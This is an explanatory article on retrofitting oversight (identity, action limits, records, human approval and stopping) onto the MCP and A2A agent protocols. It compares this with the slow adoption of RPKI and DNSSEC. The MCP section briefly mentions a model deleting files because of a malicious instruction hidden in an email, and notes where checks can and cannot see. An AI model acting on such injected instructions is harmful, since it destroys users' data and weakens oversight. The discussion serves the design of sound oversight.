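# Can oversight be retrofitted onto AI agent protocols after they are widely deployed?

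## What agent protocols do and what adding oversight to them would involve

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as searching files, changing code, booking a meeting, or handing part of a job to another agent. To do these things, it has to exchange messages with software that other people wrote. An agent protocol is a shared message format, with rules for its use, that lets agents call tools or other agents from different makers. Without one, developers write a separate connector for every pairing of model and tool, so ten models and fifty tools could need five hundred connectors.

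The two main protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 to let agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both now belong to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which A2A joined in August 2026. Such standards are meant to spare businesses the custom work of connecting agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

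Both protocols spread before there were settled ways to check whom an agent acts for, record what it did, or bring in a human. Adding these later would resemble engineers' earlier attempts to add protections to internet routing, domain names, email, the web and telephone networks after they were already in wide use.

### One tool call in MCP

In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that gives the host something to work with, most often tools, which are functions the model can call. The host creates a component called a client to connect to each server. In the documentation's example, Visual Studio Code creates one client to connect to Sentry, an error-tracking service, and then another to connect to a server for the files on the user's machine.

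The file server in that example is local. The host starts it as a process on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly, not over a network. Sentry's server is remote. It runs on Sentry's machines, communicates over HTTP as websites do, and typically serves many clients. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a local server shares the host's trust boundary, while a remote one needs the same login and access controls as any web service. The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate their callers.

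Suppose an employee asks an assistant to clear old drafts out of the company's document store, which has a remote MCP server.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. One of them is `delete_files`.
2. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one list and gives the list to the model.
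3. The model picks `delete_files` and writes out the arguments, here the names of three files. The model has no connection of its own to the server, so the host intercepts this output and routes it to the right client.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server can run the tool at once, or it can reply that it needs more input, such as a yes or no to "Delete 3 files?". In that case the client collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer included.
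6. The server deletes the files and returns a result. The host passes the result to the model, which carries on.

Until July 2026, the client and server opened with a handshake and then maintained a session. The current version drops both, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, and every request now includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities. Requests also include the client's name for debugging and compatibility, but this identifies the software, not the employee.

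### One delegation in A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a planning agent that needs a driving route and hands the job to another company's agent, which it has never dealt with before. The planner first fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a small file at a fixed address on that company's domain. The card lists the agent's identity and skills, where to send requests and how to log in. If the skills fit, the planner sends a message asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.

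The vendor's agent may answer directly. For longer work, it opens a task with its own ID, and the task moves through named states, from submitted to working and eventually to completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A task can also pause because the agent needs more input or an authorization. The planner can poll for the current state, keep a stream open, or register an address for notifications. The agent returns the finished route as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output.

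The planner never sees how the other agent produced the route. A2A treats that agent as opaque, so its model, memory, tools and plan stay hidden, even though it may well call several MCP servers. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this opacity appeals to companies because they don't have to reveal their internals, but predicts that it will make debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. The A2A specification also lets a client request that a task be canceled, but doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

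### Four oversight functions

Oversight of an agent means anything that lets a responsible party know whom the agent acts for, limit what it may do, see what it did, or stop it. That gives four functions: identity and authority, limits on action, records, and human approval and stopping. Each could sit in several places along the path of a call. One of those places is a gateway, a service between agents and tools that every call passes through. For the deletion of the three drafts, the options look roughly like this:

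| | Message format | Client | Server | Gateway | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | A field naming the employee and the agent | Attaches the employee's access token | Compares the token with the store's permissions | Turns away calls without a valid token | Signs the employee in |
| Limits on action | A field restricting the call to the drafts folder | Drops calls outside the granted scope | Refuses deletions elsewhere; caps the rate of calls | Blocks `delete_files` for a whole department | Keeps the tool off the model's list |
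| Records | A trace number common to all related calls | Logs the request and the reply | Logs which files it deleted | Logs calls from every agent behind it | Logs the conversation that led to the call |
| Human approval and stopping | A standard reply meaning "approval needed" | Carries the question and the answer | Holds the deletion until a yes arrives | Holds the call for a manager; cuts an agent off | Shows the call with a deny button; ends the run |

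A check can observe different things in each of these places. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This helps privacy, but it also means the document store cannot tell whether the employee wanted the drafts deleted or the model got the idea from a malicious instruction hidden in an email. The host has the conversation and could tell, but it belongs to whoever runs the agent, so it is a poor place for a check meant to protect other people from that party. A gateway can watch many agents at once, but only on the network, so it misses messages to a local server, which never leave the computer. A field in the message format does nothing by itself, and if anyone can write any name into it, its usefulness depends entirely on who verifies the name.

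MCP already assigns some of these duties. Its documents use MUST for an obligation and SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), servers MUST have access controls and limit the rate of calls, while a human SHOULD be able to deny a call. Human denial was also a SHOULD in the launch version (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Xiong and colleagues conclude that MCP is necessary for interoperability but incomplete for governance, and they assign most of the remaining burden to controls at the host.

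### Three kinds of retrofit

A retrofit is a mechanism that a protocol's original design lacked and that is introduced after the protocol is in wide use. The July 2026 version of MCP contains a small example of each of the three kinds, or at least of support for it.

Adding an optional field is the mildest change. For example, the new version standardizes the names of tracing fields so that log entries from the host, the client, the server and whatever the server calls next can be joined into one record. Only the software that writes or reads the trace has to change. Other software ignores the fields and keeps working, so an optional field is easy to ship, but it is also easy to leave unused.

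A mandatory rule in a new version reaches further, because every client and server that moves to that version must comply, though it does not bind those that stay on the old one. Under the same release, every request over HTTP must carry headers that name the operation and the tool, and servers must reject a request whose headers disagree with its body. Much of the work falls on the maintainers of software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release plan gave them ten weeks to try out the changes. The transition has been similar for A2A. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, the JavaScript SDK caught up in July, and the SDKs still offer a compatibility mode for the older 0.3, as Ghumare notes in advice to developers planning the move.

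The remaining option is a layer outside the protocol, usually a gateway. The foundation that hosts MCP and A2A also hosts a gateway, agentgateway, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes as managing routing, policy and observability. An organisation that installs a gateway has to direct its own agents through it, but the developers of the tools those agents use don't have to do anything. The gateway protects only that organisation's traffic.

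Changes to a protocol can make oversight at a gateway easier. The new mandatory headers let a gateway distinguish a deletion from a search without opening the message body. A server can also have selected arguments copied into headers for gateways to read. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data this way, because every intermediary on the route can read the headers.

### Publishing, checking and rejecting

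"Adoption" of a retrofit can mean that one party publishes the data needed for verification, that another party checks that data, or that the checking party rejects whatever fails. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the difference matters because a retrofit can protect almost nobody even when most parties publish, if few of them check the data and reject failures.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers are partway through adding a safeguard to the protocol's login procedure. A client that deals with many login services is open to a mix-up attack, in which an attacker gets it to mistake one service's reply for another's. To prevent this, each reply should name the service that issued it. Since July 2026, clients must check the name if the reply includes one. The maintainers expect clients to reject replies without a name only "in a future version", but they have asked login services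 to start including it now.

Published data can also be wrong. Lane (2026) built a directory of Agent Cards and reported the finding in the paper's title, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*. Counting cards on the web would therefore have overstated A2A adoption, whether or not clients verify the cards.

Bank cards are a familiar version of the problem. Suppose banks start to issue cards with a chip, which is hard to copy, and leave the easily copied magnetic stripe on the back. For some years there are shops with chip readers and shops without, a period of partial deployment. When a chip reader is missing or broken, the cashier swipes the stripe. This is fallback: accepting the old, unprotected form so that nothing breaks. It keeps customers buying, and it keeps thieves in business, because a copied stripe still works wherever a shop will take one. A shop that refuses stripes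 on its own loses sales and prevents very little fraud. All the shops might gain if they refused on the same day, yet none gains by going first, and that is lock-in. (A2A has a fallback of this sort for versions. A request with no version header counts as 0.3, the old one.)

### How widely MCP is in use

Lock-in grows with the number of parties that would have to change, so the scale of adoption matters, but it is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the MCP SDKs at over 400 million a month in July. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million in 30 days by late November, up from somewhat more than 90 million a year earlier.

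Download counts don't measure deployments, because an automated build system may fetch the same library hundreds of times a day, while a company may fetch it once and run it on thousands of machines. Other measures give very different results. Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers, but their method misses local servers and anything inside a company's network. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, a figure that shows growth but not the total number of calls.

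AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists 78,140 servers and has install counts for 24,806 of them. Ten listings account for about 65% of the measured installs. If installs even loosely track use, a retrofit adopted by the makers of a few popular packages would cover a good share of the traffic but leave a very large number of less popular servers unchanged.

### Oversight first, or repair later

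*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) argues for building oversight in from the start. It notes that the original internet developed without inherent security, and it recommends designing safety and capability together in networks of agents, because each new capability also gives attackers a new way in. Lock-in strengthens the case, because every client and server deployed without a check is one more whose operator must later be persuaded to add it. As long as systems can fall back to working without the check, anyone who still accepts messages from systems that lack it is only as protected as those systems allow.

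The opposing view is that designers don't know enough at the start to write good rules, and that people can repair a protocol once it works. MCP's record supports the first claim. The July 2026 release removed sessions, deprecated three core features, and moved a fourth, for long-running tasks, out of the core specification eight months after its introduction, because production use had shown that it needed a redesign. One of the deprecated features is logging, which the maintainers now want developers to replace with general-purpose tools. If logging had been made the compulsory audit trail in 2024, implementers would now be rebuilding their audit trails. Demanding rules at launch might also have kept developers from adopting MCP, whose first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build".

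So the disagreement is largely about whether a protocol becomes harder to change faster than people learn what to change. The July release is evidence for both sides. It broke compatibility when downloads exceeded 400 million a month, so MCP could clearly still be changed. But that release also benefited implementers, since a remote server can now run behind an ordinary load balancer without a shared session store. A rule about records or approval would require server developers to do work that mostly benefits others, and MCP has much less of a track record with changes of that kind.

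The maintainers also say that they do not intend breaking changes to be the norm. At least twelve months must now pass between deprecating a feature and removing it, and new capabilities can start as opt-in extensions, which may or may not later become part of the specification. An oversight mechanism proposed today would therefore be easiest to add to MCP as an optional feature.

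## Internet routing: RPKI

RPKI, the main security retrofit for internet routing, was an optional addition of this sort. It took about fourteen years to reach 70% of routes by one measure of adoption, and its adoption is much lower by another.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. Its neighbours add their own numbers to the path and pass the announcement on, until most of the internet has a route to those addresses. BGP does not check whether the network that first announced the addresses has any right to them.

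Networks announce the blocks of internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. When two announced blocks contain the same address, routers follow the smaller, more specific one. On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to cut off YouTube for users in Pakistan by announcing a smaller block from within YouTube's range. PCCW Global, the carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, had no signed record to check the announcement against and passed it on to other networks. YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for roughly two hours, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

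### How RPKI checks an announcement

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies that record alongside BGP, without changing BGP's messages. The *RPKI Deployment Guide* (2025) from CNNIC, China's national internet registry, describes the procedure, which has four main steps.

1. Five regional registries hand out internet addresses. Each one signs certificates for the organisations that hold addresses from it, listing their blocks. A national registry can do the same for its own members, so the chain of certificates follows the chain of address allocations.
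2. The holder of a block creates a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a signed record of which network may announce the block. A ROA can also set a maximum length, which limits how small a piece of the block that network may announce.
3. Other networks run software that downloads the ROAs, checks the signatures all the way up to a regional registry, and boils everything down to a plain list of blocks, maximum lengths and network numbers.
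4. Their routers compare each incoming announcement with the list. This is route origin validation.

Most holders never handle a cryptographic key because their registry signs and publishes the record for them. At ARIN, the North American registry, 98% of the organisations signed up for RPKI use this hosted service, according to *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026).

Suppose a hosting company runs network 64500 and holds the block 10.20.0.0/16. (Both numbers come from reserved ranges, so no real company has them.) Its ROA authorises network 64500 to announce that block, with a maximum length of /16. A router in another country then receives an announcement of 10.20.5.0/24 from network 64511, much as in the YouTube case. The router looks for ROAs whose block contains 10.20.5.0/24 and finds the company's. Next it checks whether any such ROA matches on both network and length. The network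 is wrong, and /24 is longer than /16, so the announcement is invalid and the router drops it. Traffic keeps following the company's own /16. Other announcements come out differently:

| Block | Announcing network | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | 64500 | Valid | Network and length both fit the ROA |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | 64500 | Invalid | Right network, but a smaller piece than the ROA allows |
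| 10.20.5.0/24 | 64511 | Invalid | Wrong network, and too small a piece |
| 10.30.0.0/16 | 64511 | Not found | No ROA contains this block |

Operators worry about the case in the second row. If a company splits up its address block and forgets to update the ROA, its own route becomes invalid, and it loses contact with more of the internet as more networks reject invalid routes.

Routers accept "not found" routes as if RPKI did not exist. Rejecting them is not really practical yet. CNNIC calculated from September 2025 figures that accepting only valid routes would filter out close to half of the world's addresses. On the North American network operators' mailing list (NANOG, 2026), James Bensley wrote that rejecting "not found" routes was "years away", because more than 95% of prefixes would need to have a ROA.

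This is a milder form of fallback than the bank card's magnetic stripe, which a thief can choose to use even when the card has a chip. A hijacker cannot choose "not found" for an address block that has a ROA, because the ROA makes the false announcement invalid at any router that checks. Address holders who publish ROAs therefore get protection without waiting for other holders to do the same, though they still depend on routers to check announcements.

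### From the standards to a majority of routes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, began working on the problem in 2006. The regional registries began issuing certificates in 2011, and the IETF published the core RPKI standards in 2012. Adoption was slow for some years. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) found that in January 2019 RPKI covered 12% of routed prefixes in IPv4, the older and still dominant address system.

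Soon afterwards, in 2020, eight large internet providers began validating routes, according to *RPKI rollout at Hurricane Electric* (2021) from APNIC, the regional registry for the Asia-Pacific. A ROA has little effect until networks act on it, so the timing makes sense, though other things were changing too, such as the registries' tools. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that a majority of IPv4 routes had a ROA for the first time on 1 May 2024, based on data from the monitor run by NIST, the US standards institute. IPv6, the newer address system, had reached a majority late in 2023.

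Counts for 2026 differ slightly by method but show the same upward trend. Gorman reports that the NIST monitor showed 61.7% for IPv4 on 1 April. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) shows that 59.4% of IPv4 prefixes had a valid ROA on 14 February, and APNIC's figure was 66.6% by 20 June. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) explains that the 67% figure that circulated that summer came from the carrier Hurricane Electric, which counted IPv4 and IPv6 together and got 67.43% on 29 June. IPinfo's count was 70.3% by late September, up from 54.0% a year earlier.

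### Publishing runs ahead of checking

Those percentages all measure publishing, and checking appears to be much less common. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, but only 26.6% of vantage points were behind route origin validation, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The regional figures for validation ranged from 61.3% in ARIN's territory to 13.2% in APNIC's. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no validation and 12.3% had full protection.

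Operators publish ROAs before they start rejecting invalid routes because publishing is easier. Creating a ROA carries little risk, the tools are mature, and the benefit goes to whoever creates it. A network that rejects invalid routes risks cutting its own customers off from any company that has misconfigured its ROA, and those customers will complain to their provider. APNIC lists old provisioning systems and fear of dropped traffic among the reasons for delay. Rejecting invalid routes also largely protects other people's address blocks. Servillo and colleagues call this a collective action problem, with individual costs and collective benefits. *A path forward* (Clark, Testart and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that these practices give providers little competitive advantage for the expense.

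The incentives are slightly better than that suggests. Madory and Snijders point out that a provider that rejects invalid routes also avoids sending its own customers' traffic to a hijacker. This benefit grows with every new ROA, so publishing ROAs makes checking routes more worthwhile, though checking still takes work.

### Why a few large networks protect many others

If barely a quarter of vantage points were behind validation, RPKI might seem to do very little. But networks are far from equal in BGP. At the top are the tier-1 providers, which reach the whole internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic. A false announcement from a small network usually has to pass through one or more of them to get around the world. When a tier-1 provider drops it, all the networks that would have learned the route from that provider never receive it, whether or not they check anything themselves.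 SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* concludes that adoption by smaller networks matters less now for this reason. (SIDN runs the Dutch .nl domain.)

The effect of a large network's checking also depends on whose routes it checks. In 2022 the American carrier Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its peers, the other big carriers it swaps traffic with. This had little effect because nearly all of them already rejected such routes. In April 2024 Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its paying customers as well. Madory and Snijders counted one transit-free provider that still did not reject them after that change. IPinfo (2026) reports that Sparkle, another global tier-1 carrier, began rejecting them in February 2026.

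Madory and Snijders measured the effect with RouteViews, a public archive of the routes that routers in many networks see. The average invalid route was visible from 82.5 vantage points at the start of 2022 and from 62.5 by April 2024. They excluded routes seen from fewer than ten vantage points, since many of those are internal routes that a network happens to share with the archive. Because the set of invalid routes constantly changes, they also tracked deliberately invalid test routes that Snijders and RIPE NCC, the European registry, announce alongside valid controls. The visibility of the invalid test routes fell similarly.

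*China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix is visible from 596 vantage points, one without a ROA from 595, and an invalid one from two. The first two figures show that networks aren't penalising address holders who haven't published ROAs. The figure of two probably overstates RPKI's effect, since it appears to include the sort of internal route that Madory and Snijders excluded. A third of the internet is the safer upper estimate, and a hijacker who reaches that much of it can still do harm.

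The strongest evidence that networks reject invalid routes comes from an attack that exploited RPKI. In January 2024 someone logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its RPKI records so that many of the company's genuine routes became invalid. The reach of one of those routes fell below 20%, and Orange España had an outage. The retrofit had also created a new way to knock a network offline, which becomes more effective as more networks reject invalid routes. Kentik reports that a misconfigured ROA for North Korea's four small IPv4 blocks similarly cut off the country's whole internet.

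### China's rollout in 2026

In December 2025, valid ROAs covered around 4% of China's IPv4 address space, compared with about 57% of routed prefixes worldwide, according to APNIC's *Advancing digital connectivity and innovation in China* (2025). By July 2026 coverage was 81%.

The preparation took longer than the rollout. CNNIC held a forum on routing security in October 2025, tested RPKI across several networks, and trained more than 400 people in three courses that year, according to its slides (CNNIC, 2026). It also wrote the deployment guide with China Mobile and the research institutes of China Telecom and China Unicom. These three state-owned carriers hold much of the country's address space. The guide's technical content is similar to that of other guides, but its reasons for deploying RPKI are more political. It describes RPKI as becoming a "trust pass" for international connections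 and warns that networks without it could face restricted routing or even be marginalized. It also ties routing security to national sovereignty over networks.

Then, between 1 April and 20 July 2026, the number of individual authorisations that CNNIC published rose from 2,336 to 95,535. (One ROA can contain thousands of these, each pairing a block with a network.) The number of networks they named went from 290 to 806. Kentik's breakdown shows where the largest increases were:

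| Network | Authorisations, 1 April | Authorisations, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, backbone | 100 | 20,761 |
| China Mobile, Jiangsu | 11 | 5,312 |
| China Mobile, Zhejiang | 6 | 4,255 |
| China Telecom, Suzhou | 0 | 3,094 |
| China Telecom, main network | 4 | 2,768 |
| China Unicom, Guangdong | 2 | 2,321 |
| Tencent Cloud | 2 | 2,316 |

A single ROA for China Mobile's backbone grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. The ten networks with the largest increases account for about half of total growth, and nine of them belong to the three carriers. IPinfo attributes almost 60% of the year's worldwide gain, counted by addresses, to China.

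This shows that a long delay need not mean a hard problem. China's RPKI coverage had been near zero for years, and a registry and a few carriers fixed most of that in under four months once they agreed to. They needed no cooperation from abroad. Networks elsewhere were already rejecting invalid routes, so the new records began to work as soon as CNNIC published them. Kentik's account doesn't mention a government order, but with state-owned carriers an agreement may differ little from an order, so it is hard to say how much of this was voluntary.

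Adoption is unlikely to be as fast everywhere. In ARIN's region only about a fifth of organisations have signed up for RPKI, and around 15% of those have never created a ROA. No single meeting could get all of these organisations to act. Outside China the share of addresses in valid routes rose by 5.2 points over the year, a little less than the year before, so there was no general acceleration. But concentration is not unique to China. In the same year the share rose from 23% to 99% in Egypt and from 16% to 84% in Kazakhstan. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025), in *ru-RPKI-ready*, estimated that if just ten organisations acted, global coverage would rise by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6.

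The surge in China was also in publishing records. Validating routes against those records is a separate task, and the plans for it inside China are more modest. In May 2026, APNIC (2026) announced an agreement with an internet exchange in Hangzhou whose members include the three carriers. The agreement is to offer training and pilot a local copy of APNIC's records, which APNIC expects to make validation faster and more consistent.

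### What the origin check misses

A router doing origin validation compares the last network number in the path with the ROA. The path is just a field in the message, so a hijacker can write the correct number into it. On 17 August 2022 an attacker announced a /24 of Amazon's addresses, which the cryptocurrency service Celer Bridge relied on, and put one of Amazon's own network numbers at the end of the path. Amazon's ROAs allowed announcements as small as a /24, so every validator would have marked the false route valid. Ipregistry reports that the hijack lasted about two and a half hours and that the attacker stole roughly $235,000. Tighter maximum lengths would have made the attack harder but still possible.

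Origin validation also misses accidental route leaks, in which a network passes on routes it should have kept to itself. For instance, a small company with two providers might announce every route it learned from one to the other, and end up carrying traffic between them. These announcements pass the check because their origins are correct.

BGPsec, which the IETF standardised in 2017, was designed to secure the path. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so the receiver can verify every step. Servillo and colleagues describe it as "essentially undeployed". If one network along the path hasn't adopted BGPsec, it strips out the security information, and the receiver gets an ordinary BGP route.

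A rough calculation shows how much worse BGPsec does than origin validation when adoption is partial. If a random share *p* of networks adopts each mechanism and a route crosses *n* networks, BGPsec works only if all *n* have adopted it, which has probability *p*ⁿ. Origin validation stops a false origin if any one of them checks, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With half of all networks taking part and four on the route, these probabilities are about 6% and 94%. Real adopters are not random, and large carriers would count for more in both cases. Still, a network that publishes a ROA early benefits from whatever checking already exists, while adopting BGPsec early brings almost no benefit.

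Two simulation studies tested whether BGPsec or something like it could get past this stage. *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Phillipa Gill, Michael Schapira and Sharon Goldberg, 2011) assumed that providers care about revenue rather than security. In its model, networks that have adopted path security use it to choose between otherwise equally good routes. A provider that adopts it therefore attracts some paying traffic, and its rivals adopt it to win that traffic back. When the simulations started with a small, well-chosen set of early adopters, most of the internet eventually adopted path security.

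In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Robert Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) examined how much protection users would get while only some networks had adopted path security. They surveyed 100 network operators about how they would rank secure routes, then simulated attacks under the policies the operators favoured. Path security added only meagre benefits to those of origin validation, because a network that ranks cost or path length above security will drop a secure route for a false one that looks cheaper or shorter. Protection was much better where networks ranked security first, but operators were mostly unwilling to do this. Together, the two studies are discouraging, because the tie-breaking rule that made adoption spread in the first study is one under which adoption achieves little in the second. Both results come from models, and the market has not tested the first because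 the early adopters it needed never came forward.

The newer attempt, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), returns to the design that worked for ROAs. It leaves BGP's messages unchanged and adds another signed record, in which a network lists its upstream providers. Suppose the hosting company from earlier lists network 64496 as its only provider. A hijacker at 64511 then announces the company's block with a path that makes 64511 look like the company's provider. The origin check passes, but 64511 isn't on the list, so a router that checks ASPA will reject the route if it came from a customer or a peer. (The rules are looser for routes from a router's own provider, because a legitimate path can cross one link between peers.) If a network has published no list, the router treats that step as unknown and doesn't reject the route for that reason alone, so ASPA can be useful long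 before every network adopts it.

Adoption is early but rising fast. The number of networks with a published list rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, and APNIC (2026) put the share at about 0.5% early in 2026. In *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, Zhang (2026) counted 4,136 networks on 16 November 2026, or roughly 5%. These figures measure only publishing, and the specifications were still drafts. Zhang also shows why the raw count can mislead. Nine of the 15 networks that publishers most often name as their provider have no list of their own, including Hurricane Electric, which 621 networks name. Routers can check the step from those customers to Hurricane Electric, but not the step above it. Of the 70 networks that have declared they have no provider, 53 don't appear in any observed path.

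Even if ASPA were deployed everywhere, many routing attacks would still be possible. Servillo and colleagues sort these attacks into eight kinds and find that four have no cryptographic defence. In one such incident, in May 2025, some routers passed along a malformed message and others dropped their connections when they received it. This set off more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds, though nothing that RPKI checks was wrong. Servillo and colleagues also expect attackers to shift towards whatever nobody validates as prefix hijacking becomes less rewarding.

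### Registries, MANRS and regulators

The regional registries did more than anyone to make publishing easy. They already kept the authoritative list of who holds which addresses, so RPKI mostly meant turning that list into signed records. Nobody keeps a comparable list of which AI agents act for whom. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) found that the registries' servers also distribute about 91% of all authorisations. All five registries have committed to supporting ASPA by the end of 2026, according to ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025).

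Registries can also hinder RPKI's use. To use ARIN's records, a network has to accept a long legal agreement that protects ARIN from lawsuits, and some providers refuse. Madory and Snijders compared two deliberately invalid test routes and found that the one with its ROA at ARIN spread slightly further than the one with its ROA at RIPE NCC. They think the agreement is the likely reason.

Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) is a voluntary initiative whose members commit to good routing practice, including RPKI. In 2024, ROAs covered 71% of its participants' routes, compared with just over half of routes worldwide. This is weak evidence that membership increases adoption, since networks that care about security are more likely to join. China Telecom joined in late 2020 after several major leaks, and Kentik knows of no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since then. Almost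 all of that period came before China's ROAs, so the improvement is probably due to ordinary filtering and care.

Commercial pressure has played a part, though its effect is hard to measure. Some cloud companies, with no regulator involved, require customers who bring their own addresses to create ROAs first. Gorman lists such requirements among the reasons for growth at ARIN.

Governments have mostly encouraged RPKI or adopted it themselves. The Dutch government said in 2023 that it would upgrade routing security on all its own networks by the end of 2024. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed that broadband providers prepare plans to reduce routing risks and report on their progress. This was a notice of proposed rulemaking, as Testart and colleagues say, which does not require providers to do anything. Gouda and colleagues mistakenly call it a ruling. It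 is unclear whether the FCC has taken the proposal any further. IPv4 coverage had passed 50% a month before the proposal, and the largest increase since then was in China.

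## Domain names: DNSSEC

DNSSEC is the retrofit that protects domain names. About a third of internet users rely on software that checks its signatures, but only 7% of domains have signatures that the software can verify. Routing has the opposite imbalance, with many more networks publishing records than checking them.

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.nl into the numerical address of a server. A program called a resolver looks up the address. Most people use the resolver their internet provider runs, and others use a public one such as Google's 8.8.8.8 or Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1.

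Plain DNS answers contain no proof of where they came from. If an attacker gets a false answer to the resolver before the true one arrives, the resolver may accept it, and a customer who types in a bank's name then connects to the attacker's server. Resolvers also store answers for a while to save time, so one forgery can misdirect everyone who uses that resolver. Censors forge answers too, and APNIC's *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) gives the blocking of Facebook in China as an example.

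### How a resolver checks an answer

DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) adds a digital signature to each set of records. The records remain readable to anyone, but altering them invalidates the signature.

A zone is a part of the name system that one operator manages, such as .nl or example.nl. It typically has two keys, as Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*. The zone signing key signs the ordinary records, and the key signing key signs the zone signing key. The zone above, called the parent, holds a fingerprint of the key signing key in a DS (Delegation Signer) record. An operator can therefore replace the zone signing key alone, but replacing the key signing key also requires a change at the parent.

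Suppose a browser needs the address of www.example.nl, and the resolver has nothing stored from earlier lookups.

1. The browser sends the name to the resolver.
2. The resolver asks a root server, at the top of the hierarchy. The reply gives the location of the .nl servers and the DS record for .nl. The resolver comes with the root's public key built in, so it can verify this record.
3. The resolver fetches .nl's keys and confirms that they match the DS record. It can now verify anything .nl has signed, including the DS record for example.nl.
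4. It does the same with example.nl's keys, then checks the signature on the address itself.
5. It sends the address to the browser.

If example.nl has no DS record, the .nl servers return a signed statement confirming this, and the resolver accepts an unsigned answer. This fallback is mild, like "not found" in RPKI. An attacker cannot pass off a protected domain as unprotected without forging the parent's signature.

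Signatures expire, so operators have to keep renewing them. If example.nl's operator forgets, a resolver that checks signatures rejects the answer and returns SERVFAIL, a general error code, even though the website is running and its address is correct. The user sees an ordinary "can't reach this site" page that doesn't mention signatures or offer a warning to click past. A neighbour whose resolver doesn't check signatures can open the site as usual. Resolvers can attach a more specific code for technicians, but during an outage in May 2026 a bug made Cloudflare's resolver attach one that suggested a connection problem.

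### From the first specification to a signed root

The IETF published the first DNSSEC specification in the late 1990s. Under that design, a zone that changed its key would have had to send new signatures to every zone below it, which was unworkable for a zone the size of .com. The 2005 redesign replaced this exchange with the DS record. *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* (Hoffman, 2023) still lists the 2005 documents as the core specification.

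In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that forging DNS answers was much easier than people had thought. A resolver matches each reply to its question by an ID number with only 65,536 possible values. Previously, an attacker who guessed wrong had to wait for the stored answer to expire before trying again. Kaminsky's attack avoided the wait by asking for one made-up name after another under the target domain, which gave the attacker a new guess each time. The forged replies also included a false record for the whole domain. Software makers responded by randomising a second number that attackers would have to guess, which made the attack much harder, though not impossible, without using DNSSEC.

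The attack still made DNSSEC more urgent, according to Eranet, a domain registrar. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, signed the root zone in July 2010, and the Dutch registry SIDN signed .nl a month later. CircleID's *How Do You Crawl DNSSEC at Internet Scale?* reports that by December 2020 all 1,195 of ICANN's generic top-level domains, which include .com but not country domains like .nl, had deployed DNSSEC.

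Even the root needs upkeep, because ICANN has to replace its key from time to time. Every validating resolver must have the new key beforehand, or it will stop resolving names. ICANN postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because its data suggested that some resolvers weren't ready (Wessels and Arends, 2026). The second took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the replacement had gone to plan, though it had received reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

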